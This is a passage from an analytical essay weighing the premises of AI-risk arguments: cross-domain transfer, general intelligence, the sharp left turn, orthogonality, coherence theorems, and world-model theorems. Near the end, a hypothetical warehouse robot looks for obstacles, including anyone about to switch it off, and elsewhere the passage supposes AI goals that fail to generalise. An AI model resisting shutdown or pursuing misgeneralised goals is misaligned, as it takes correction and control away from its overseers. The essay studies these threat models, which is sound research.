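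Their mathematical model treats an answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. In the simplest case, training keeps only a set $S$ of strategies, those that similar training problems reward most, and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new problem, and $\pi_0$ gives the probabilities before training, the chance of choosing a strategy that works becomes

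$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}.$$

Suppose a model uses strategies A, B and C with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training on mathematics keeps only A and B. If only A can solve a problem, the model's chance of solving it rises from 0.5 to 0.5/0.8, or about 0.63. If only C can solve it, the chance falls from 0.2 to zero. In this explanation, transfer depends on whether two tasks reward the same strategies, so it doesn't require a general faculty of reasoning. The researchers derived the explanation under strong simplifying assumptions and claim only that their results are compatible with it.

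Other recent experiments found less damage. *ROSS* (2026) took a newer Qwen model that had already been through reinforcement learning and trained it again on selected parts of its own attempts. Retraining on mathematics improved its scores on every code and instruction-following benchmark measured. Retraining on code left its mathematics average about the same, at 75.0 compared with 74.2. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tried several kinds of reinforcement learning on mathematics with two small models, and every kind maintained or slightly improved the models' scores in programming and general reasoning.

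Transfer may also work better in one direction than the other. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) trained models to choose the best of several candidate answers. Practice on mathematics improved their choices in programming, but programming practice helped little with mathematics, perhaps because faulty programs can pass their tests, making feedback less reliable. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that practice on ordinary chat requests, with another model scoring the replies, helped with mathematics and code nearly as much as practice on mathematics did. If so, models probably learn little mathematics from this kind of training and mostly get better at using what they already know. Gains on open-ended tasks required a scoring model and grew as the practice requests became more open-ended.

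*Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (2026) reports the finding closest to premise 2. It trained a model to use a teacher's comments on mathematics problems. After this training, the model's first answers to programming problems were about as good as before, but it did notably better over a conversation in which the teacher commented on test results. Skill at using feedback should be useful even in domains nobody thought to include in training.

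These experiments show that practice in one familiar domain can improve or worsen performance in another. None of them tests a domain that is entirely new to the model, because the text that language models learn from before any reinforcement learning already includes code, science and exam questions.

### The *g* factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single variable, *g* or general intelligence, explains the pattern. Researchers usually calculate *g* from the *first principal component*, the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between people. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), this component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance. Estimates of *g* from different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95,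 and *g* strongly predicts educational attainment and job performance.

All this makes *g* a reliable statistical pattern, but it may not have a single cause. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that test scores correlate because the tests draw on some of the same small skills. Suppose each test draws equally on six unrelated skills, and two tests share three of them. Their scores will correlate at 3/6, or 0.5, even though no general ability exists. Another theory is that different abilities help each other develop during childhood, in which case ability would carry over between domains without a common mechanism.

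*g* also describes only differences between people. If everyone had the same general reasoning faculty, it would cause no differences in test scores and so would contribute nothing to *g*. We therefore can't infer from the pattern whether humans have a general faculty that other animals lack.

### The main factor in AI benchmarks

Researchers have repeated the analysis with AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. In April 2026 Krakauer analyzed 19 models' scores on five benchmarks and found that the first component explained 90% of the variance. But models improve at everything over time, which makes scores rise together whatever the cause. When Krakauer removed the straight-line trend over release dates, the share fell to 77%.

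*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a larger sample of 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. Earlier analyses differed on the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one that found a general factor explaining 65.6% of the variance, and another, of 29 models, that found three separate factors. Krakauer notes that David Ilić and Gilles Gignac, who conducted the first of these, interpreted their factor as achievement because it resembled acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve new problems.

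Krakauer also argues that models are becoming more specialised. Among four models from September 2024 onwards, the first component explained only 64% of the variance on four benchmarks, compared with 92% for eight models from the previous year. He acknowledges that four models are too few to support a conclusion. He also finds that, once the first component is removed, most pairs of benchmarks are negatively correlated, with an average correlation of $-0.24$. This is weaker evidence of specialisation than it appears, because his five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. If the remainders vary by similar amounts, this alone makes the average correlation about $-1/4$.

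Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank in one subject is a good predictor of its rank in another, although Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any test.

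Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible reasons why a single dimension explains so much of the variance in its data, about half. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability controls performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay for each of them because customers want them all. The three companies with chess and law budgets are in a contingent world. Removing the trend over time would not reveal that the abilities are separate if some companies outspent others in the same year.

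A weaker second dimension in Epoch AI's data is slight evidence for the contingent world. Models that score high on it do well on long practical tasks but less well on vision and advanced mathematics, and the five highest scorers are all versions of Anthropic's Claude. This pattern seems to reflect Anthropic's focus on programming, which did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. But the dimension is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI doesn't consider it strong evidence.

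### Time horizons in different domains

A correlation also doesn't measure how far apart a model's abilities are. If three models score 90, 92 and 94 in one subject and 10, 12 and 14 in another, the correlation is perfect even though every model is bad at the second subject. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which adapted human cognitive tests for AI systems, found this kind of "jagged" profile. The systems were proficient in areas that depend on knowledge but had critical weaknesses elsewhere, especially in storing long-term memories.

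METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compares ability across domains by estimating time horizons on nine existing benchmarks. In software, science questions and mathematics contests, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving system grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

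So models had become very skilled at programming without becoming comparably skilled at using a mouse. As one possible reason, METR mentions that a computer-use benchmark's developers found inaccurate clicks in 75% of the failures they examined, so models might have reasoned well and still failed. The figures are also rough because many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and models have improved greatly since then. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, updated in 2026, still predicts that horizons will differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks.

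### Whether there is a core of general reasoning

Yudkowsky's main evidence for a common mechanism is the human species. Natural selection shaped human brains for problems such as making stone tools and getting along in small groups, but humans went on to build nuclear reactors and travel to the Moon with little further change to their brains. In *A Central AI Alignment Problem* (2022), Soares predicts that AI will make a similar leap, which he calls the *sharp left turn*. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will start to generalise well enough for it to master fields such as physics and bioengineering, while the methods that had kept it aligned stop working.

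Thane Ruthenis goes further in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, arguing that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Ruthenis thinks Yudkowsky and Soares hold a similar view, but adds that they may disagree with this way of putting it. The argument starts from Turing-completeness, the ability to run any program given enough time and memory, which a machine either has or doesn't. Ruthenis argues that people can likewise model any mathematical object, if necessary with pen and paper. Any agent in a world too large to fit in its head needs the same ability, because it can't know in advance what kinds of thing it will have to understand.

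Turing-completeness is all-or-nothing, but a toy computer with a few simple rules can have it and still need longer than the age of the universe to do anything useful. Ruthenis accepts that general intelligence could likewise start out weak, with little computing power and little influence over the rest of the system. The system would then become general before any leap in its abilities. Ruthenis still expects a leap, because language models are already so capable that the first one to become general might start far ahead of people.

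Language models can do arithmetic with a made-up variable name such as "vulpnftj". Ruthenis explains this by saying that they have an enormous stock of ready-made procedures with blanks to fill in, but can't invent new ones. GPT-6 Astra's success at learning unfamiliar games on ARC-AGI-3 counts against this view, though a defender could say that the games only recombine familiar ideas. Ruthenis concedes that it is very hard to tell from the outside whether a system has general intelligence, which makes the claim hard to refute or support with evidence.

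Robin Hanson has argued against the idea that intelligence has a core since he debated Yudkowsky in 2008. *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014) describes intelligence as just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Hanson expects machines to eventually do nearly all of them better than people, but through many separate improvements. An average can rise even if nothing inside the system corresponds to it, as happens when companies train systems on chess and law.

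K. Eric Drexler describes how such a world might work in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). In his model, *comprehensive AI services*, many systems each do a limited job with limited resources, and some of those jobs are to develop new services. If a customer needs something new, the development services build a system for it. Together the services can cover any domain without a single agent whose abilities carry over. The spending on specialised training data that Epoch AI describes fits Drexler's model quite well, but the products fit it less well because the leading companies mostly sell single models meant to do everything.

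Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argue that even human intelligence isn't general. They say people seem general to themselves because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with a computer, and writing a program that beats him isn't particularly hard. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk object that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a human brain could in principle learn anything computable. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

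That reply is correct, but it barely weakens premise 2. The range of tasks people can handle includes engineering, medicine, politics and war, and an AI whose abilities carried over only within that range could still be very dangerous. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves propose that the field aim for AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do. Such a system would satisfy premise 2 for most practical purposes, whether or not it was called general.

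The transfer experiments are too mixed to settle the dispute. They fit Hanson's view better than the idea of a single ability that improves everything at once, since the same mathematics training improved one model's planning and worsened another's. But Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that small models don't yet have the core they describe. A sharp left turn should make computer use and other lagging skills catch up with programming all at once. METR's 2025 comparison found no such convergence, although Soares was predicting a future change and didn't claim it had begun.

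### Whether capabilities generalise further than alignment

Soares and Yudkowsky also claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment, meaning that an AI's skills will keep working in new situations after its tendency to do what its designers want has failed. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that an AI can learn from the results of its mistaken predictions in every domain, but that only people can correct its mistaken goals, and only when they notice them. If the warehouse robot underestimates how far it takes to stop on a wet floor, it will skid into the shelves, and it can learn from the crash. If it delivers red parcels when it should go by address, there will be no crash for it to learn from.

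Soares supports the claim with the example of human evolution. Natural selection favored people who spread their genes, and the skills it produced also work far outside the ancestral environment. But people did not adopt spreading their genes as a goal, and they invented contraception.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope replies that evolution shaped genes, while each person learned far more within a lifetime, and culture then let people pass on what they had learned. He attributes humans' sudden gain in ability to this faster process beginning to accumulate knowledge. AI developers already adjust what a network has learned directly, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar sudden gain in AI. His argument is weaker for AI agents that keep notes, share them and learn from them after training, because that more closely resembles culture.

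Beren Millidge argues the opposite in *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024). He says it is usually easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about. People write constantly about what they value, so a model that learns from their writing acquires a detailed understanding of human values with little extra training. Acting competently in the world over long periods is much harder to learn. A language model might easily recognise that a cure for a disease would be good without being able to find one.

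The two sides partly mean different things by alignment. Millidge gives good reasons to expect a model to recognize what people want in new situations. Yudkowsky and Soares can accept this, since a capable system would need to understand people anyway, but still deny that this understanding will determine what the system does. Millidge's argument therefore also requires that training make a model act on its judgement of what is good, and that the model keep doing so outside training. Experiments on which goals carry over test this more directly.

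Cheng and colleagues found a small piece of evidence on this point. After training on mathematics, both models scored lower on two safety benchmarks, which measure how accurately a model refuses requests. Qwen's score on one of them fell from 74.0 to 66.3, while its planning and programming improved. Soares would expect this. But Qwen also got worse at using tools, which is a capability, and Gemma's safety scores fell by less than two points while most of its other scores fell too.

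### What transfer would establish

Even if an intelligent system's abilities carry over to every domain that matters, as premise 2's defenders claim, that wouldn't establish any of the later premises. A system that only answered questions, but did so correctly in every field, would satisfy premise 2, so premise 3 needs a separate argument that the system has a goal. Premise 4 doesn't follow either, even if the system has one. If its owners moved the warehouse robot to a hospital, it would soon learn the corridors and read the labels on the medicine trolleys, but it could use those skills to deliver red boxes, correctly addressed boxes or something it never aimed at in the warehouse.

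Ruthenis considers goal-directedness inseparable from general intelligence, but even this view doesn't support Premise 5. Ruthenis says that a general intelligence can be aimed at any objective, and an ability that works equally well for every objective gives no reason to expect a simple one.

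## Whether being intelligent implies pursuing a goal

Premise 3 is that a highly intelligent system pursues some goal. Its defenders appeal to the meaning of "intelligent", to theorems about consistent choice, and to what solving hard problems requires. In the theorems, a goal is a description that fits the system's behaviour, whereas the other two arguments are mostly about goals that the system represents and acts on.

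### The meaning of the word

Even if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, a system can have that ability without having a goal of its own. For example, a satnav can find a good route to any address in the country, but it has no destination until a driver types one in.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, found a related problem in the standard argument that AI could cause human extinction. They reconstruct the argument like this:

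- Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
- Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
- So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in 2012. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any *final goal*, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. For example, a highly intelligent agent could have counting grains of sand as its final goal.

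The orthogonality thesis assumes that the agents it describes have final goals, so it can't be evidence for premise 3. It also concerns only what is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that writers defend this claim about possibility and then rely on a stronger one, which makes hostile AI seem more likely than the thesis shows.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but in different senses of "intelligence". The premise about losing control relies on *general intelligence*, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The orthogonality thesis relies on *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find good means to a given goal.

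They then try each sense of intelligence in both premises. If both premises use general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. People can ask whether their goals are worth having, and someone brought up to count sand could think it over and stop. A system that exceeds people in every domain should be able to do the same.

If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence throughout the argument, it is unclear why the AI would be dangerous. A chess program picks good moves but has no information about the world beyond the board. To threaten anyone, it would have to work out that it needs electricity, or that people could switch it off. Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, and a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They see no reason why a system that can step back from its task like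 the general would not also question whether its goal is a good one.

Müller and Cannon give the example of AlphaGo+++, an imaginary and vastly improved Go program. People who worry about AI suppose that it could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but apparently not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon consider this distinction arbitrary.

General intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, but it doesn't follow that whatever is true of instrumental intelligence is also true of general intelligence. For example, believing that the Earth is flat doesn't limit how good a person can be at arithmetic, but it does limit how good they can be at astronomy, even though astronomy includes arithmetic. Similarly, the parts of general intelligence that go beyond finding means might limit which goals an agent keeps.

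The mathematician Olle Häggström denies that there are any such parts. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he points out that considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. An intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence leads it to reject the idea. An agent whose only standard is the number of Go games it wins will reject the thought that something matters more than winning for the same reason.

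Häggström applies this to an AI that maximises the number of paperclips. If something prompts it to ask whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, it has to judge the change by some standard, and its standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal. He allows exceptions. For example, a more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and offer to maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then change its goal because that would lead to more paperclips.

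Häggström concedes that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind. It might not be able to if three things were all true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them will act on them. Philosophers dispute all three claims, and Häggström doubts that all three are true. He also describes an intermediate possibility, suggested to him by Stuart Armstrong, that reflection might lead an AI to one of a limited number of stable goals, depending on where it started.

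Häggström has the better argument about whether reflection would make an AI benevolent, because the ability to question a goal doesn't supply a standard for judging it. But he assumes an AI with one goal that it knows perfectly, whereas people have many desires and judge some of them by others. He attributes our flexibility to confusion about what our final goals are, and says it is debatable whether we have any. If highly intelligent people may lack a final goal, an intelligent AI may lack one too. The dispute therefore gives premise 3 no support. It is more relevant to premise 4, since a system that revises its goals on reflection may not keep them outside its training.

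*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects orthogonality on biological grounds. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved because they helped organisms survive, so what an animal learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect goals in intelligent animals, but a weaker one to expect them in a language model, which learned from text without needing any of it to survive. The argument also doesn't refute Bostrom's thesis, because it covers only agents that evolved and the thesis covers every possible agent.

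### What consistent choice requires

Many writers on AI safety have instead argued from mathematics that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes lose things it values for nothing in return. They expect advanced AI to avoid such mistakes, and therefore to behave as if it were maximising something.

They often cite a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. It concerns choices between *lotteries*, which produce various outcomes with known probabilities, and it uses four axioms:

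- *Completeness.* Given lotteries $X$ and $Y$, the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, or $Y$ at least as much as $X$.
- *Transitivity.* If it likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$, and $Y$ at least as much as $Z$, it likes $X$ at least as much as $Z$.
- *Independence.* If it strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$, it also strictly prefers "$X$ with probability $p$, otherwise $Z$" to "$Y$ with probability $p$, otherwise $Z$", for any $p$ between 0 and 1.
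- *Continuity.* If it strictly prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, some mixture of $X$ and $Z$ is better than $Y$, and some other mixture of them is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ such that the agent likes $X$ at least as much as $Y$ exactly when

$$\sum_o P_X(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_Y(o)\,u(o),$$

where $P_X(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ in lottery $X$.

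We derive the utilities from the agent's choices. Suppose we assign a utility of 1 to delivering a parcel on time and 0 to losing it. If the warehouse robot is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a gamble with a 70% chance of on-time delivery and a 30% chance of loss, late delivery has a utility of 0.7.

The theorem assumes an agent that has preferences. It doesn't show that every intelligent system has preferences or that an agent calculates utilities, and it doesn't restrict what counts as an outcome.

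### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that maximising expected utility doesn't imply having a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function if an outcome can be an entire history, including everything the agent did.

The function is easy to construct. Let $\pi$ be the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action, $\pi(h)$, after any history $h$. For a run of $T$ steps, define

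$$U_\pi = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\left[a_t = \pi(h_t)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the action at step $t$, $h_t$ is the history up to then, and the bracket counts 1 if the equation is true and 0 if it is false. An agent that follows $\pi$ gets $T$, the highest possible score, whatever happens around it. If the warehouse robot has a fault that makes it lie on the floor and twitch, it perfectly maximises the utility function that rewards exactly those twitches.

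This function is also as complex as the behaviour. We can turn a program for $\pi$ into one for $U_\pi$ by adding a few lines that compare each action with the one $\pi$ gives. Conversely, we can recover $\pi$ from a program for $U_\pi$ by trying every possible action after a history and seeing which one scores the point. The Kolmogorov complexities of $\pi$ and $U_\pi$ therefore differ by at most a constant, so calling the robot a maximiser of $U_\pi$ just redescribes its twitches.

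The claim has content only if we restrict what counts as a goal. A goal must have a short description and concern outcomes in the world, such as where the parcels are at the end of the day and how much charge is left in the battery. A short description alone isn't enough, because a robot that always picks the first option on a list has a short policy, and so a short $U_\pi$, but isn't pursuing anything in the ordinary sense. When goals must concern outcomes, a robot that carries one parcel to the north door and back all day counts as wasteful, since it could have left the parcel in the same place with a fuller battery.

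Training might supply this restriction, although the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't. If the company scores the robot on where parcels end up and how much power it uses, training will tend to eliminate pointless trips. That is a reasonable argument that the robot will act as though it cares about outcomes, but it depends on how the company trains the robot, not on the robot's intelligence.

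*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, one of the replies to Shah, accepts his logic but argues that he misses an important connection between consistency and goals. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, describes such a connection in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), arguing that consistency can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out.

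In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It accepts an upgrade to \$7 that adds morning classes, then a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. It ends up paying \$6 for evening access, when it could have paid \$5 for an ordinary membership. Suppose the program contains preferences for saving money and for better memberships, but weighs them differently in each comparison. Then both the program and its makers have a reason to correct it, even though an observer could say that it wanted exactly this sequence of choices. Grace expects the correction to produce a consistent shopper, not one that values odd sequences of purchases.

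She concludes that there is pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, but doesn't claim to know how strong it is. Humans are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years. She also notes that the argument may not apply to a system that has nothing like preferences. The pressure she describes would therefore make existing goals more consistent, but it's hard to see how it could give a goal to a system without one.

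### Whether preferences must be complete

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more basic objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. AI safety writers often cite theorems as proof that an agent will be liable to choose a strategy it considers worse than another available one, unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Thornley checked these theorems and found that none proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't deal with such choices. The Complete Class Theorem does, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

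A *money pump* is a series of trades that would leave an agent with faulty preferences worse off. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gave a money-pump argument for each of the four axioms. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on assumptions that may be false, and that the arguments for three of the axioms all assume the fourth, completeness.

Completeness can fail even though an agent always has to choose something. Suppose someone can have either a Fabergé egg or their long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer the egg. But they might still prefer neither, in which case they have a *preferential gap* between the two, which completeness forbids.

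The money pump for completeness exploits the gap. The person can take the egg now, or give it up for a later choice between the album and the egg minus a dollar. Nothing in their preferences stops them from giving up the egg and then choosing the egg minus a dollar, which would lose them a dollar for nothing.

Thornley's solution is for the agent never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. A person who has given up the egg therefore takes the album. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows what trades are coming and can predict its own later choices, this policy never requires it to act against a preference. The policy also protects the agent from every money pump for completeness.

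One critical commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* says that the cited theorems are clearly relevant to coherence, whatever we call them, and that completeness seems quite reasonable. The commenter asks for a realistic example of a highly intelligent and economically useful system with incomplete preferences. One candidate is an AI that learns its values from people, because people's preferences seem to be incomplete.

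Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, identifies a problem with having gaps in preferences. His axiom of *Negative Dominance* says that an agent should prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Suppose a robot scores results for speed and safety, and prefers one lottery to another exactly when the average is higher on both. It can take a certain score of 1 on both, or toss a fair coin that gives 3 for speed and 0 for safety on heads, and the reverse on tails. The robot prefers the coin toss, which averages 1.5 on both. This violates Negative Dominance, because the robot doesn't prefer either result of the toss to the certain one, as each is worse for speed or safety.

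This robot satisfies Independence but violates Negative Dominance. Lederman proves that the two axioms conflict whenever preferences are incomplete over a rich enough range of outcomes. An agent with such preferences must therefore violate at least one plausible axiom, but this doesn't show that training will make its preferences complete. Even if every advanced AI had complete preferences and satisfied the other axioms, Shah's objection would still apply, because the AI might only be maximising something like $U_\pi$.

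### What hard problems require

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Ngo debated these questions on a chat server run by MIRI. Shah (2022) summarised the debate in his Alignment Newsletter. He wrote an earlier version of the summary for a discussion in which he and Yudkowsky returned to the debate, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022).

Yudkowsky argues that to change the course of history, an AI would need plans that work in the real world. Plans usually fail unless someone has predicted their consequences, looked for obstacles and found ways around them. He thinks a long list of shallow rules can't do this. Developers keep the systems that do the most impressive things, so they will eventually get systems that search for plans in this way, whether or not they meant to. But selecting systems for impressive results doesn't determine which goal those plans serve.

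If a plan has 20 steps with ten options at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible plans. If a million of them work, choosing at random would succeed about once in $10^{14}$ attempts. A system that regularly finds a working plan must have some way of favouring the plans that work. It could have memorised plans for familiar problems, but for a new problem it needs to search by working out what different plans would lead to.

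Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a system has to weigh consequences perfectly. People do it poorly, but he thinks they can steer the future to the extent that something in their thinking resembles a search over consequences.

Ngo noted that AI had already solved several grand challenges, such as chess, with systems far less general than people had expected. He suggested several ways AI might do valuable work without becoming a dangerous agent. It could help with research on AI safety, which might not require long-term plans in the real world. It could also state a plan for a goal people give it, without carrying the plan out. Developers could constrain its reasoning, or build it to look for plans based on properties other than their outcomes, such as deference to a user.

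Yudkowsky replied that an AI good enough at safety research to make a difference would almost certainly be dangerous already. He argued that even an AI that only states plans could be dangerous, because people might carry out a plan without understanding that it aims at something slightly different from what they meant. He accepted that constrained systems are possible, but he expected the constraints to weaken the search for plans, so he thought the first artificial general intelligence probably wouldn't have them.

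I find Yudkowsky more convincing about danger than about premise 3.

His reply shows that a search for plans can do harm wherever its target comes from. But a search needs a target only while it is running, and that target can be a user's latest request. The argument gives good reason to expect capable systems to pursue goals during difficult tasks, but much less reason to expect one goal that lasts from task to task.

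### Ngo's six traits

In his 2020 report *AGI Safety from First Principles*, Ngo had already divided the idea of a goal-directed agent into six traits, each of which he treats as a matter of degree. He discusses the report in an interview with Filan, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022). For each trait, the last column of the table gives an example of a warehouse robot that lacks it.

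| Trait | What a system with the trait does | A robot without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | Understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world | Plans routes as if it could never block an aisle itself |
| Planning | Considers many possible sequences of actions, including long ones | Turns left whenever its camera detects red |
| Consequentialism | Chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes | Follows the handbook even when the parcel will go astray |
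| Scale | Takes account of effects far away and far in the future | Ignores everything after the current delivery |
| Coherence | Is unified internally behind the plan it judges best | Has one routine that loads parcels and another that unloads them |
| Flexibility | Adapts its plans as circumstances change | Keeps driving at a blocked door |

Yudkowsky's argument applies most directly to planning, consequentialism and flexibility, because a system without them would struggle with any long task in a changing world. It supports expecting scale only as far as the task requires. A robot that schedules a year of deliveries has to think a year ahead, but it could ignore everything outside the warehouse. A very intelligent system could therefore have some of these traits to a high degree and others hardly at all, so premise 3 isn't simply true or false.

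### A theorem about models of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must contain a learned model that predicts its environment.

The agent is a *goal-conditioned policy*, a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The environment is a fully observed Markov process, which means that the agent sees the complete state and that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on that state and the agent's action. These probabilities must stay fixed, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but for every goal in a large set, its chance of success must be close enough to the best possible chance.

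The proof works by offering the agent bets and observing which ones it takes. Suppose the robot's gripper picks up a wet parcel 70% of the time, and we want to find this number from the robot's choices alone. We give it this goal: "Press the green button and then succeed in at most $k$ of 100 attempts, or press the red button and then succeed in more than $k$." Assume it can't fail on purpose. The button it presses shows which result it is betting on.

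If $k$ is 50, more than 50 successes is much more likely than 50 or fewer, so a competent robot presses red. If $k$ is 90, it presses green. A perfect robot switches from red to green at $k = 70$, since the chance of at most 69 successes is about 45% and the chance of at most 70 is about 54%. A robot that always gets at least 90% of the best possible chance must also switch there. One that gets only half the best possible chance could switch anywhere from 68 to 72, so its switching point still gives the gripper's success rate to within two percentage points. The estimate becomes more accurate with more attempts.

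We can recover the probabilities that govern the whole environment by repeating this for every state and action. The agent's policy must therefore contain that information, even if its developers never tried to build a model of the environment. The argument applies only to agents that pursue goals with several steps, not just immediate ones.

"Contain" here means that someone could extract the model from the policy. The agent need not have a separate component that simulates the world, or consult one before acting. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers use "world model" in many senses, and that even a policy can count as having one implicitly. The original theorem also assumes that the agent can see its whole environment, which no real warehouse robot can. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*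 (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of it.

One of Ngo, Chan and Mindermann's conditions for an internally represented goal is that the system represents predictions about what its plans would lead to. Richens and colleagues show in their theorem that the agent must contain the information needed for those predictions. But they supply every goal from outside, and the agent has to do well on all of them, including opposites such as "more than 70" and "at most 70". This competence is therefore no evidence that the agent favours any outcome when nobody has given it a goal.

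### A robot that does as it is told

Suppose a warehouse company buys a robot that pursues whatever aim an operator types in and drops it when the next instruction arrives. On Monday it stacks parcels by a door, and on Tuesday it clears them away. This robot could have any level of instrumental intelligence. Under the orthogonality thesis, it could also have any final goal, but the thesis doesn't imply that it has one between instructions.

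The robot's ranking of outcomes reverses overnight, and an operator could drain its battery by giving opposite instructions every ten minutes. Its preferences can still be consistent if we treat the instructions as part of the history and say that the robot prefers to do what the operator last asked. That utility function is short, but it doesn't favour any particular arrangement of parcels. Any pressure to stop the wasteful trips would come from the company, which pays for the electricity.

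Yudkowsky's argument applies to this robot while it works on a hard instruction. If the company tells it to clear the warehouse by midnight whatever happens, it will look for obstacles, including anyone about to switch it off. It could do serious damage before the next instruction, even though its goal came from the operator and would have expired at midnight. The theorem of Richens and colleagues also implies that if the robot can carry out a wide range of multi-step instructions, its policy contains an accurate model of the warehouse, including the operators and the off switch if they are part of that environment.

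The robot therefore satisfies premise 3 only in the sense that it pursues the goal of the moment. Someone could argue that it has a lasting goal, which is to follow instructions. Premise 4 would then require it to follow them in the same way outside its training, where it may be unclear what counts as an instruction. For example, it might find a note on a parcel that reads "Take me to the south door", or hear a stranger shout from the loading bay. Alternatively, training may have given the robot a further aim that it pursues by obeying, but its intelligence alone is not evidence of this.

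## Measuring whether a system has a goal

Most attempts to measure how far a system has a goal start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's account of the different ways we can explain what a thing does. In the *physical stance*, we predict its behaviour from its make-up and the laws of physics. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires, and predict that it will act on them. On this view, a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps us predict its behaviour.

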